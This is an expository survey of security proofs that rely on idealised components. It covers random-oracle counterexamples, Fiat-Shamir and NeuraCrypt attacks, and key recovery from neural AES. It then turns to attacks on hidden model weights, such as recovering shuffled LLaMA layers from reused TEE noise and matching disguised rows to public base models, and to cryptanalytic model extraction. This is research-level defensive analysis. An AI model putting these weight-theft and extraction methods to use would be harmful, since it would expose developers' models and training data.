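They prove that the scheme meets the goal with random oracles if a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. They also prove that, whichever real functions replace G and H, some secure cipher becomes insecure when combined with the scheme.

The scheme always encrypts the same K in the same way, so anyone who knows K can check whether a ciphertext contains it. The cipher uses K as its key, so it can be designed to leak information when its input is a public key together with the ciphertext that carries K, and to behave normally otherwise. The cipher is still secure on its own, because an attacker who doesn't know K can't produce that ciphertext, but in the combined system the sender transmits it openly. With random oracles, the cipher can't carry out the check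 because it has no access to the public-key scheme's oracles. Real hash functions are programs, so a designer can build them into the cipher and make the check possible.

Bellare and colleagues admit that this cipher is contrived, but argue that the result still matters because Hash ElGamal resembles practical schemes and nothing about it looks suspicious.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, long-standing critics of how cryptographers use proofs, argue in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to security and leads to confusing papers. They consider the counterexamples to the random oracle model contrived, and argue that attempts to avoid random oracles have produced weaker schemes.

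A newer attack on the Fiat-Shamir method tests the first half of that reply. Fiat-Shamir turns an interactive proof into a file that anyone can check. In an interactive proof, the prover sends a first message, the verifier sends back a random challenge, and the prover answers it. With Fiat-Shamir, the prover computes the challenge by hashing the first message. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover can't know the challenge before choosing the message. The cryptographer Matthew Green introduces the attack in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), after warning that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

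Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard system for proving that a program produced a given output. Its designers had not built it to fail. The cheating prover chooses a program that computes the hash function itself. The program can then compute the challenge for its own proof and choose a false result whose error disappears at the point the challenge tests. The attack can be adapted to any hash function. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before but allows a proof of a false output. A verifier couldn't detect the change by testing only the program's behaviour.

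In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. He calls the circumstances only slightly less weird than in earlier results and "still highly contrived", which fairly describes the program but not the proof system. A cheating prover can't put the hash function in the program if a verifier writes it and fixes it in advance. But a prover who supplies the program has good reason to supply a contrived one. An AI company could be in that position if it used such a proof to show customers which model had produced an answer, because the company would supply the model.

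The second half of Koblitz and Menezes's reply, which compares random oracles with the alternatives, still holds, because an attack on one use of random oracles doesn't show that schemes designed without them are safer. But the attack does make it unsafe to dismiss a counterexample as contrived without checking whether an attacker could create the contrived conditions.

### NeuraCrypt's ideal encoding

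NeuraCrypt is a method for encoding private training data. A hospital could publish encoded X-rays, and others could train a model on them without seeing the originals. The method cuts each image into patches and runs them through a neural network whose secret random weights are the same for every image. The network also adds a marker for each patch's position. The method then shuffles each image's patches independently.

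NeuraCrypt's designers also defined an ideal encoding, which uses a secret one-to-one mapping to replace each image with a random image that has the same label, such as "healthy" or "diseased". Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, confirm that this ideal is extremely strong. An attacker who picks two images with the same label and receives the encoding of one can only guess which one was encoded, even after seeing the encodings of all other images.

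But NeuraCrypt's real network doesn't work this way, because it never receives the labels. The ideal's two main properties are that images with the same label have identically distributed encodings and that an encoded image keeps its true label. Carlini and colleagues prove that any encoder with both properties needs so much information about the labels that training a model becomes pointless.

The idea of the proof is that anyone with such an encoder could label images almost perfectly from two examples, such as one healthy and one diseased X-ray. They could encode each example many times under new keys. Every encoding keeps its label, so this yields a training set of any size. They could then train a classifier on it that does somewhat better than chance for each label. To label a new X-ray, they would encode it many times, classify each encoding and take the majority vote. The new encodings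 follow the same distribution as those of one of the two examples, so with enough votes the answer is almost certainly correct.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked the real scheme in a challenge that its designers had published. The attacker must match a set of original images to their encodings, which are given in random order. Random guessing gives one correct match on average. The attack first trains networks to judge whether an original patch and an encoded patch belong together. The networks are up to 80% accurate, compared with 50% for chance. Combining the patches of each image gives a rough matching. The researchers report that this matching is correct for about 2% of images and that further steps raise this to 50% and then 100%. The attack matched all 14,643 images in the challenge in under six hours on one machine.

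NeuraCrypt's designers replied that this was the wrong attacker. They argued that a real attacker would have the encoded X-rays and other public X-rays. They accepted that an attacker might also get a few of the originals, but said that someone who already had all of them would have no reason to attack. They had published a second challenge for the realistic attacker, who has to recover the secret encoding function, and it remained unsolved.

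Carlini and colleagues answered that the first challenge would have been impossible to solve if NeuraCrypt had met the ideal definition. They compared the reply to dismissing a break of IND-CPA because nobody had yet recovered the key from ciphertexts alone. A patient could also get an original by having a scan and asking for a copy. And they argued that some completely insecure schemes would pass the second challenge, but the designers disputed this.

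The attack refutes any claim that the network comes close to the ideal encoding. It doesn't show that a hospital's likely attackers could read its X-rays, and Carlini and colleagues write that NeuraCrypt was still safe to use when attackers saw only the encodings. They say the attack needs a small number of known originals, but their reported results are for complete sets of 10,000 or more. Their proof rules out encoders that meet the ideal, but does not rule out every encoder made from a neural network. But a hospital can't recall published data, so an attack discovered ten years later would expose the same patients. For data that stays public, it is therefore better to assume the stronger attacker, even if no such attacker exists today.

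### A cipher inside a neural network

A developer may want a neural network to decrypt its own inputs, or to check that a user has permission to run it. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the network itself carries out the cipher. Networks compute with real numbers, so an attacker can submit a "message" whose bits are 0.3 or −7. An ideal cipher is defined only for 0s and 1s, so it has no specified output for such a query.

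In slides also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir, one of the researchers, uses a small search problem to show how much this matters. A network built from the operation ReLU(z), which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, computes:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

For inputs of 0s and 1s, the output is 1 for the secret string 101 and 0 for all others. An attacker limited to bits has to try strings one by one, up to 2ⁿ of them for n bits. With real numbers, the attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one input at a time. The output is 2.5 when x₁ or x₃ is raised and 0 when x₂ is raised, so the attacker learns the string after three queries. The same method recovers a 128-bit string in 128 queries.

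The attack on AES uses the same freedom. AES begins by XORing each message bit x with a key bit k. In a network, the natural way to do this is:

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

This is correct for bits, but for other numbers it gives the distance between x and k. The attacker changes x from 0 to 0.1 and then to −0.1. The result is 0.1 both times if k is 0, but 0.9 and then 1.1 if k is 1. These differences usually carry through to the final output, so the attacker learns the key bit. The attacker in this model can't see or change the key, and only submits messages and reads outputs.

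Restricting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent the attack. AES next replaces each group of eight bits using a fixed table, in which only the entry for 01010010 gives eight 0s. In the network, that is the only entry where small changes to the inputs leave the table's outputs unchanged. For each group, the attacker tries up to 256 values until small changes no longer affect the output, then XORs that value with 01010010 to get eight bits of the key. Repeating this for all sixteen groups gives the full 128-bit key. Gerault and colleagues report a 100% success rate against full AES-128, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research published their code in July 2026 with a "Results Reproduced" badge.

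Longer keys may not help much, but two preprints give conflicting evidence. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports recovering the whole key for all three AES key sizes, tested on 1,000 random keys per size. The number of queries grew only linearly with the number of rounds. Five months later, *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) stated that known attacks recovered only the first round's key. Its attack needed about 2³⁹ queries to recover the second round's key, and an attacker needs both keys to break AES-256. The difference may come from how directly each attacker can reach the layers that contain the key.

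Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected version. It rounds inputs below about 0.33 to 0 and inputs above about 0.66 to 1, and forces every output to 0 if any input lies in between. They prove that real-valued queries then reveal no more about the key than binary queries do. The protection adds only a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

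This proof also assumes exact arithmetic, another idealised component. Computers store a limited number of digits, and Kim and Lee found an input that the protected network fails to round to a bit. With 128 queries, they recovered the first round's key, which for AES-128 is the whole key. Such inputs exist in all four number formats they tested, including 64-bit numbers, so higher precision doesn't remove the weakness.

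The protected version's rounding step can fail when precision is limited. It computes 3 × (ReLU(x − 0.33) − ReLU(x − 0.66)), which should give about 1 for any large x. But near x = 3,000,000, the standard 32-bit format can only store multiples of 0.25, so for that x the two terms become 2,999,999.75 and 2,999,999.25, and the result is 1.5. Kim and Lee block their attack by forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 before this step. Whether the whole construction can be proved secure with limited precision remains open.

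### Choosing an idealised component

The analyst should first check whether the real object exposes more than the oracle. The attacker may have the object's code, see its timing or submit inputs that the oracle would refuse. If so, the analyst can add that access to the oracle and try the proof again. For example, if the ideal cipher had been required to accept real numbers, its designer would have had to decide what it should return for an input of 0.3. If an attacker can only reach the network through a server that first converts every input to bits, the ordinary ideal cipher may be good enough.

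Everyone who can run the real object must also be able to query the oracle, including other parts of the system and any program that the attacker supplies. Hash ElGamal and the Fiat-Shamir proof both fail this test, because in each case the proof excludes the oracle from somewhere the real code can be used. A random oracle is more reasonable when a developer hashes a master key to produce a separate key for each layer of a model, since no outsider supplies a program for the system to run. Watermark proofs that use random oracles or ideal error-correcting codes need the same check.

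Another test is *whether any real object can meet the ideal*. No published hash function can replace a random oracle in every scheme, no obfuscator hides every program, and NeuraCrypt's ideal needs an encoder that already knows the labels. A proof that uses an impossible ideal can still be valuable, because it may rely on only some of the ideal's properties, such as that nobody can find two strings with the same hash. The analyst should then state that property as the assumption and drop the oracle. Canetti suggests research in this direction, and a few schemes already work this way.

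The last test is *whether the proof fails safely if the real object only approximates the ideal*. With a secret key and ordinary bit inputs, a cipher can pass. Suppose no efficient attacker can tell the cipher from a random mapping with an advantage above ε. Then:

Pr(break with the real cipher) ≤ Pr(break with the random mapping) + ε

If the gap were larger than ε, one could tell the two apart by running the attack and checking whether it worked. An ε of 2⁻⁶⁰ therefore adds at most 2⁻⁶⁰ to the attacker's chance of success.

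A public hash function can't have such a bound, because anyone can run its program on one string and compare the result with the oracle's answer. The protected neural cipher has no such bound for limited precision either, and a single badly rounded value exposed its key. In such cases a small difference between the ideal and the real object is not evidence that the risk is small, so the analyst has to test the actual implementation.

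## Encrypted and hidden weights

A block cipher with a secret key is nearly indistinguishable from a random permutation, its ideal, so encrypting a weights file is the easy part of protecting a model. Protection becomes harder when the weights have to be decrypted for a computer to use them.

### Weights in storage

Developers usually encrypt stored files with authenticated encryption, which attaches a short tag to each ciphertext. If someone without the key changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the decryption program rejects the file. The standard security game is the Left/Right game with a decryption oracle added, and the attacker can also win by producing a new ciphertext that passes the tag check.

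Meeting this standard takes little compute. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If one processor core encrypts 2 gigabytes a second, 32 cores can encrypt it in about half a minute.

The proof assumes that each encryption under the same key uses a new number, called a nonce. AES-GCM, a common scheme of this kind, turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits and XORs it with the data. If a developer encrypts two versions of a layer with the same key and nonce, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the stream and get the XOR of the two versions. If one version is public, the attacker can then compute the other.

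The game also assumes that the attacker never gets the key. Developers often encrypt the weights with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one that stays inside a key-management service. Anyone who can make the service decrypt the first key can read the weights, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of the edited access policy. A claim about encrypted storage should therefore list every person and program able to request that decryption, including any engineer's test job with the same permissions as the inference server.

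### Computing with disguised weights

When an app runs its model on a phone, the attacker controls the whole device. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of the models in mobile apps were stored unencrypted. Encrypted models were still vulnerable because an attacker could copy the decrypted weights from memory.

Decrypting the weights only inside a TEE would prevent this, but phone TEEs have little memory. Sun and colleagues used a development board whose TEE gave programs 14 MB, while AlexNet, an older image classifier, takes up 242 MB. The TEE also can't use the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which can make running a whole network up to 50 times slower.

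Most of the computation takes place in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. In MobileNets, a family of small image classifiers, these layers hold about 95% of the weights and take 99% of the running time. ShadowNet disguises these layers and runs them on the GPU. It keeps the other layers in the TEE, together with the secrets needed to undo the disguise.

The weights of an image classifier come in small blocks called filters. For each filter w, ShadowNet picks a secret number λ and a random mask f, and gives the GPU:

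ŵ = λw + f

Because the layer is linear, the output of ŵ is λ times the output of w, plus the output of the mask f. The TEE recovers the true result by subtracting the output of f and dividing by λ. Computing the output of f inside the TEE would be slow, so ShadowNet places the masks among the filters and has the GPU compute their outputs too. In the paper's example, a layer of 64 filters becomes 64 disguised filters and 12 masks, with several filters sharing each mask. ShadowNet shuffles all 76, and only the TEE holds the order.

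An attacker could also recover a layer's weights by collecting enough pairs of its inputs and outputs and solving the resulting equations. The TEE therefore adds a random mask to the input and removes its effect from the output, using a new mask for every layer and every run. On the phone processor, the protected models took 61% to 221% longer than the originals.

Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the operating system and sees everything outside the TEE, but can't use side channels. They wanted this attacker to learn no more than someone who can only query the model, apart from some facts about its architecture. According to their theorem, all the filters that could have produced a given disguised filter remain equally likely. But this can only be true if the attacker considered them equally likely beforehand, and an attacker who has a similar model doesn't.

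Another scheme, NNSplitter, leaves most weights readable but changes a small number so that the model performs badly. It keeps the positions and original values of the changed weights in the TEE. Its designers considered attackers who try to repair the altered model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). If the original came from a public model, an attacker could also compare the altered model with the public one. The altered weights might stand out because they differ more from the public values than the rest do.

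### Recognising disguised rows

Many developers download a public model, called the base model, and fine-tune it on private data instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the private model still resembles the base.

A matrix with two rows shows why this defeats shuffling and scaling. The numbers are invented.

| | Public base | Private model |
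|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (2, 1, −1) | (2.1, 0.9, −1.0) |
| Row 2 | (1, −3, 2) | (1.0, −2.9, 2.2) |

The developer multiplies the first private row by 3 and the second by 4, then swaps them. The GPU receives (4.0, −11.6, 8.8) and (6.3, 2.7, −3.0). Neither looks like a row of the base, but scaling a row by a positive number doesn't change its direction. The attacker can compare directions with the cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles:

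cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

| | Base row 1 | Base row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4.0, −11.6, 8.8) | −0.34 | 0.998 |
| (6.3, 2.7, −3.0) | 0.999 | −0.28 |

The attacker now knows the rows have been swapped. To estimate the scale of the first disguised row, they divide its dot product with base row 2 by that base row's dot product with itself. The result is 56.4 / 14 = 4.03, and dividing the disguised row by 4.03 gives (0.99, −2.88, 2.18). This estimate is much closer to the private row than the base row was, so the attacker has recovered most of what the private training added.

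Longer rows make matching easier. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 random numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a true match is easy to detect.

ShadowNet's masks also hinder the attacker. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) removes them by subtracting the disguised filters from one another. If two filters share a mask, it cancels, and if one of the two is the mask itself, only the original filter remains. The masks vary about 100 times as much as the weights, so the attacker can easily see when a subtraction has worked. The attacker then matches each recovered filter to the nearest one in the public model, which put more than 95% of the filters in the right position.

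Their description of ShadowNet leaves out the secret factors λ, so the experiment doesn't show how much those would have helped. They probably wouldn't have helped much, because 76 filters give only 2,850 pairs, and an attacker could compare the direction of each pair's difference with the base, as in the example.

### Five schemes against a better-informed attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested ShadowNet and four other schemes: DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and SOTER. Their attacker takes a public model with the same architecture and copies every exposed weight into it. The attacker then queries the protected model with fewer than 1% as many inputs as the developer trained on, and trains the copy on the answers, which are only labels such as "cat", without confidence scores.

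The main experiments covered three image classifiers and four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy for one of the twelve combinations, a ResNet18 trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The last column gives the average, over all twelve combinations, of how the copy's accuracy compares with the black-box baseline.

| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of copy | Average relative to baseline |
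|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers and secrets | 78.5% | 4.28× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76× |
| Black-box baseline | Whole model | 15.4% | 1.00× |

All five schemes did little better than no protection. DarkneTZ and Magnitude had done well in their designers' tests, but those tests used attackers who didn't start from a public model. Because attackers can download public models for free, the tests overstated how well these schemes protect any app built on one.

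The schemes also failed to hide which examples were in the training data. With the whole model in the TEE, the attacker could only guess, and was right 50% of the time. Against SOTER, the best of the five schemes on this measure, the attacker's success rate was on average 1.16 times as high.

The ratios depend on the small number of queries. A larger query budget would raise the baseline and shrink the ratios without making the schemes safer, as in the invented example with 500 and 50,000 queries.

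*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports similar results. Copies of the protected models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.57 times for copies of unprotected models.

### Separating public from private weights

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of work, because developers train the whole model on private data before deciding which parts to hide, and by then private information has spread through all the weights. Their scheme, TEESlice, reverses the order. It leaves the public model unchanged and adds small pieces, called slices, which are the only parts trained on private data. The GPU runs the public model's linear layers, and the TEE runs the slices and the nonlinear layers.

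Training starts with many slices. The developer repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. On average, the TEE performed about 5% of the computation. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, whose accuracy mostly improved because the new base was a larger network.

Stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline, a far lower ratio than for the other schemes. For one network, the copy reached 31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 15% for the baseline, though this may be because the two attacks started from different public networks. In further tests with 50 to 30,000 queries, the researchers found no statistically significant difference from the baseline, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that nothing leaks.

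The protection still slows the model down. On a desktop computer, TEESlice was on average 18 times as fast as running everything in the TEE, but ResNet18 processed 47 to 65 images a second, compared with 289 without protection.

TEESlice also suits only models built from a public base with small additions. Li, Zhang and colleagues say it can protect large language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A company that trains its own model from scratch has no public part to run on the GPU.

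### Is hiding a fifth of the weights enough?

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* claims that hiding about a fifth of a network's weights is enough. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that scheme, but they tested a similar one, SOTER, which hides 20% of the layers and scales the rest. Copies stolen from SOTER were still 3.76 times as accurate as the baseline.

They also measured how much of the computation each scheme would have to move into the TEE before theft became as hard as with the whole model inside. ShadowNet has no such setting, so they left it out. For the other four, the averages ranged from 82% to 95%. Many cases needed 100%, and the lowest needed 37%. These are shares of computation, which can differ from shares of weights, but they make a general rule of one fifth implausible when the attacker has the base model.

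How much of a model needs protection depends on the attacker's goal. Protecting the last layers was enough to hide which examples were in the training data, and took only 17% of the computation on average. Protecting a fifth may also be enough for a network trained from scratch, if no similar model is public. A developer who relies on the claim that partial protection is enough should therefore state the attacker's goal and which related models are available.

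### Reused noise

TEESlice and ShadowNet both need to hide the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. TEESlice uses a one-time pad, a random mask used for only one message. Suppose a layer multiplies by 3, the secret input is 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The TEE picks a random mask, say 90, and sends 5 + 90 = 95. The GPU returns 3 × 95 = 285, which leaves a remainder of 83. The TEE already has the mask's result, 3 × 90 = 270, which leaves 68, so it subtracts and gets 83 − 68 = 15. Since every mask from 0 to 100 was equally likely, an attacker who sees the 95 on the GPU learns nothing about the 5.

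The TEE has to know each mask's result in advance. Reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper worried that a busy device would run out of masks, and the researchers replied that the device could fetch new ones from the developer.

The masks are a much bigger burden for large language models. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, study this with TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles a language model's weights and keeps the order in the TEE. In LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, one matrix in each layer takes up 224 MB, and the TEE must multiply each fresh mask by that matrix. In their test, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear when the TEE did this.

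A shortcut reduces this to 3.6 seconds. At startup, the TEE stores a few random vectors, for example ten, and their results. For each new mask, it multiplies these vectors by fresh random numbers and adds them up. It gets the mask's result by combining the stored results using the same random numbers.

The masks almost never repeat, but they are no longer independent, which breaks the one-time condition. In the simplest case, there is a single stored vector, (1, 2), and every mask is a multiple of it, such as (7, 14) or (30, 60). If the secret input is (a, b) and the multiple is α, the GPU receives (a + α, b + 2α). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 2a − b, whatever α was. With ten stored vectors and 14,336 numbers per message, an attacker can form 14,326 independent combinations in which the mask cancels.

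The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose what to send it. The attack on one shuffled matrix has two steps:

1. The attacker sends all zeros a few more than ten times. The replies contain nothing but masks, which show the attacker how to cancel any later mask.
2. The attacker sends a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, cancels the mask, and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the complete order.

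For LLaMA-3 8B this takes 14,346 queries.

| Model | Time to recover one layer's order |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 101 minutes |

At that rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original on a set of maths problems, and without the TEE it ran at 240 tokens (word pieces) a second instead of 18. Unlike the attacks that match rows, this one doesn't need a public base model, so training a model from scratch doesn't protect it.

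Saini and colleagues also tried two countermeasures. Drawing each mask from a random subset of the stored vectors only increased the number of queries the attack needed. Storing more vectors slowed the attack proportionally, but a TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 of them for LLaMA-3 8B.

The same flaw undermines checks on whether the GPU computes correctly. SOTER hides test inputs with known answers among the real ones and builds them from ten stored vectors. An attacker who watches enough runs can distinguish the test inputs from the real ones, answer the test inputs correctly and falsify the rest.

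These results come from simulations of the protocols, and they don't break every scheme that uses masks. SOTER's design includes the shortcut for its checks. For TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet, Saini and colleagues argue only that the schemes would need it to handle large models. ShadowNet's published design uses fresh masks, and loading them takes about 200 milliseconds per image for MobileNets. If a developer speeds up such a scheme by reusing stored noise, the original security argument no longer applies.

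### Scattering weights in GPU memory

A company that rents servers also faces other attackers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers outsiders who can read raw data but don't control the server that runs the model. They might use another machine in the data centre, a neighbouring GPU, or a device attached to the connection between processor and GPU. The paper treats the company's own server, operating system and drivers as trusted.

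Ordinary software stores each layer's weights in long unbroken stretches of GPU memory, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow copying, but it doesn't encrypt anything.

In the tests, an attacker with a raw copy of GPU memory grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. This rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but the attacker couldn't rebuild 64 MB in that time with it. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The model ran no slower, but took about one second longer per gigabyte to load.

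These are good results against an attacker who has to guess the order, since even 64 MB is 32 pages, which have about 10³⁵ possible orders. But an attacker with the public base model can recover the order by comparing each page, which holds about a million weights, with the pages of the base, as in the two-row example. An 8-billion-weight model fills about 8,000 pages, so this takes at most 64 million comparisons, which one computer can do quickly. It should work whenever the attacker can split the base into pages at the same points, which is likely if both models run on the same software. Jain and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses this comparison.

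Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make theft more expensive than training an equivalent model, and they don't claim that it keeps the weights secret. They accept that anyone who can read the server's memory map can defeat it. CloakLM therefore stops an outsider who gets a raw copy of a model, provided no related model is public. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, stealing it may cost little more than making the copy.

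### The attacker to plan for

A claim that hidden weights are safe on someone else's machine should hold against an attacker who knows the scheme, has the public base model, and can observe and query the trusted execution environment (TEE) over many runs. These assumptions are realistic because designers publish their schemes, the base model is free to download, and whoever controls the machine can observe every run without extra effort.

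A developer can drop the base model from this list only if no relative of the private model is public. Training from scratch isn't always enough, because the developer may have released an earlier version or a customer may have leaked one. The developer has to repeat this check whenever a new model comes out, since attackers can keep the disguised weights and wait for a suitable base. The developer can assume a limit on the number of runs only if the TEE enforces it, because the attacker controls everything else on the machine.

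## Recovering a model from its answers

Even if nobody ever breaks the TEE that holds a model's weights, customers still receive the model's answers, and each answer reveals something about the weights because it depends on them. Encryption can limit an attacker to the black-box baseline but can't push them below it, because a service that hid this information too would have to stop giving correct answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, make the same point about secure inference, in which developer and customer compute the answer together under encryption. The standard guarantee of secure inference doesn't cover what the answer itself reveals, and they note that work in the area often assumes, without saying so, that the answer reveals little.

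### Three kinds of copy

*Exact recovery* of the weights is never literally possible from answers alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Since 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) equals 6 × ReLU(x − 2) for every x, nobody who sees only outputs can tell which of the two the network contains. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore count the weights as recovered if they match the originals after reordering and rescaling.

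A *functionally equivalent* copy gives the same outputs as the original, whatever its weights are. Carlini and colleagues define this for a model f, a copy g and inputs x from a stated set:

Pr(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0, the copy is never off by more than ε.

A *similar* copy only has to agree with the original on most ordinary inputs, like the copies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the labels of protected models. High agreement says little about the weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built copies of two small networks that agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. When they stopped using the original's weights to work out the signs of the copy's weights, the signs became less accurate but agreement stayed high. (Their method reads other internal values of the original, so it doesn't show what an outsider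 could do.)

A competitor who wants to offer the same service may be satisfied with a similar copy. The weights are more useful to someone who wants to evade a spam filter or pull private training data out of the model.

### Extraction as a chosen-plaintext attack

In model extraction, the attacker picks inputs and tries to work out the model's weights from the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is similar to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which the attacker picks messages and tries to work out the key from their encryptions. They argue that it would be very surprising if neural networks resisted extraction. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist chosen-plaintext attacks, whereas developers design networks to be accurate.

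The comparison is imperfect. Distinguishing a cipher from a random function is enough to break it, but model extraction only succeeds if it reveals weights. Networks also compute with real numbers, so rounding errors make extraction harder. But real numbers help the attacker too, because a ReLU network's output changes in proportion to a small enough change in its input, whereas a good cipher scrambles its output completely when one bit of the message changes.

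A network with one input and one neuron shows how an attacker uses this:

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) + 1

The attacker asks for f(0) and f(1) and gets 1 both times, so the slope there is 0. The answers for x = 5 and x = 6 are 19 and 25, so the slope there is 6. This second line reaches 1 at x = 2, where the neuron switches on. After four queries, the attacker has 6 × ReLU(x − 2) + 1, which is functionally equivalent to the original.

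When the model has several inputs, the attacker finds a point where a neuron switches and measures how much the slope along each input changes there. The ratios between these changes are the ratios between the neuron's weights. If the steps are small enough, no other neuron switches, so the other neurons' contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts the slope on one side of the point from the slope on the other.

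The attacker still has to find out on which side of the switching point the neuron is active. At x = 2, the slope of ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1, and the slope of ReLU(2 − x) rises from −1 to 0. The change is 1 in both cases, and in a larger network the other neurons can make the two cases hard to tell apart. Researchers call this problem sign recovery. After solving it for the whole first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

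### What the attacker is granted

The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives the network's complete numerical output. It also assumes 64-bit arithmetic, ReLU neurons and no limit on queries. The largest network in the tests had about 100,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than 2⁻²⁵. Most of the companies that Grosse and colleagues surveyed did not report allowing close to that many queries.

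Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions. The first attack found the signs by trying every combination, so each additional neuron doubled the work. Researchers eliminated this doubling in 2024, and by 2026 they had extended practical extraction from three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) to eight.

A company might round its model's outputs to hide the small differences that the attacker measures. Researchers who tested this defence adapted the attack to measure slopes over longer distances and recovered the models anyway.

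Many services return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Suppose a network with two inputs answers "cat" if x₂ is greater than ReLU(x₁ − 2), and "dog" otherwise. The boundary between the labels is flat until x₁ = 2 and then slopes upward. An attacker can find a point on it by taking one input with each label and repeatedly halving the distance between them. Twenty queries locate the point to within a millionth of the original distance. The attacker can trace the boundary this way to find the bend at x₁ = 2, where the neuron switches on.

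*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used such bends to recover weights up to their sign. Sorting the bends by neuron was a slow step in earlier attacks. For 2,000 bends, the paper's method cut the time for this step from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. The table shows the results for a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons and for LeNet-5, an old image classifier whose first layers scan the image with small filters.

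| Target | Queries | Time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 21 million | 3 minutes | All 64 neurons |
| Second layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | All 64 neurons |
| Third layer | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 26 of 64 neurons |
| LeNet-5, filter layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | All filters |

The 2020 attack needed about 30 queries per weight, compared with over 400,000 for the second layer in the table. Returning only labels therefore means extraction takes many more queries, but does not prevent it.

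In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out every step of an attack using only labels. Their targets were trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often the copies agree on real images.

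The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require knowing how many neurons a layer has. The attacker first guesses one, then raises the guess by one at a time. If the layer has three neurons and the attacker guesses five, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, because two of the guessed neurons don't exist. The method needs numerical outputs. Shen and colleagues report successful attacks on a wide range of networks.

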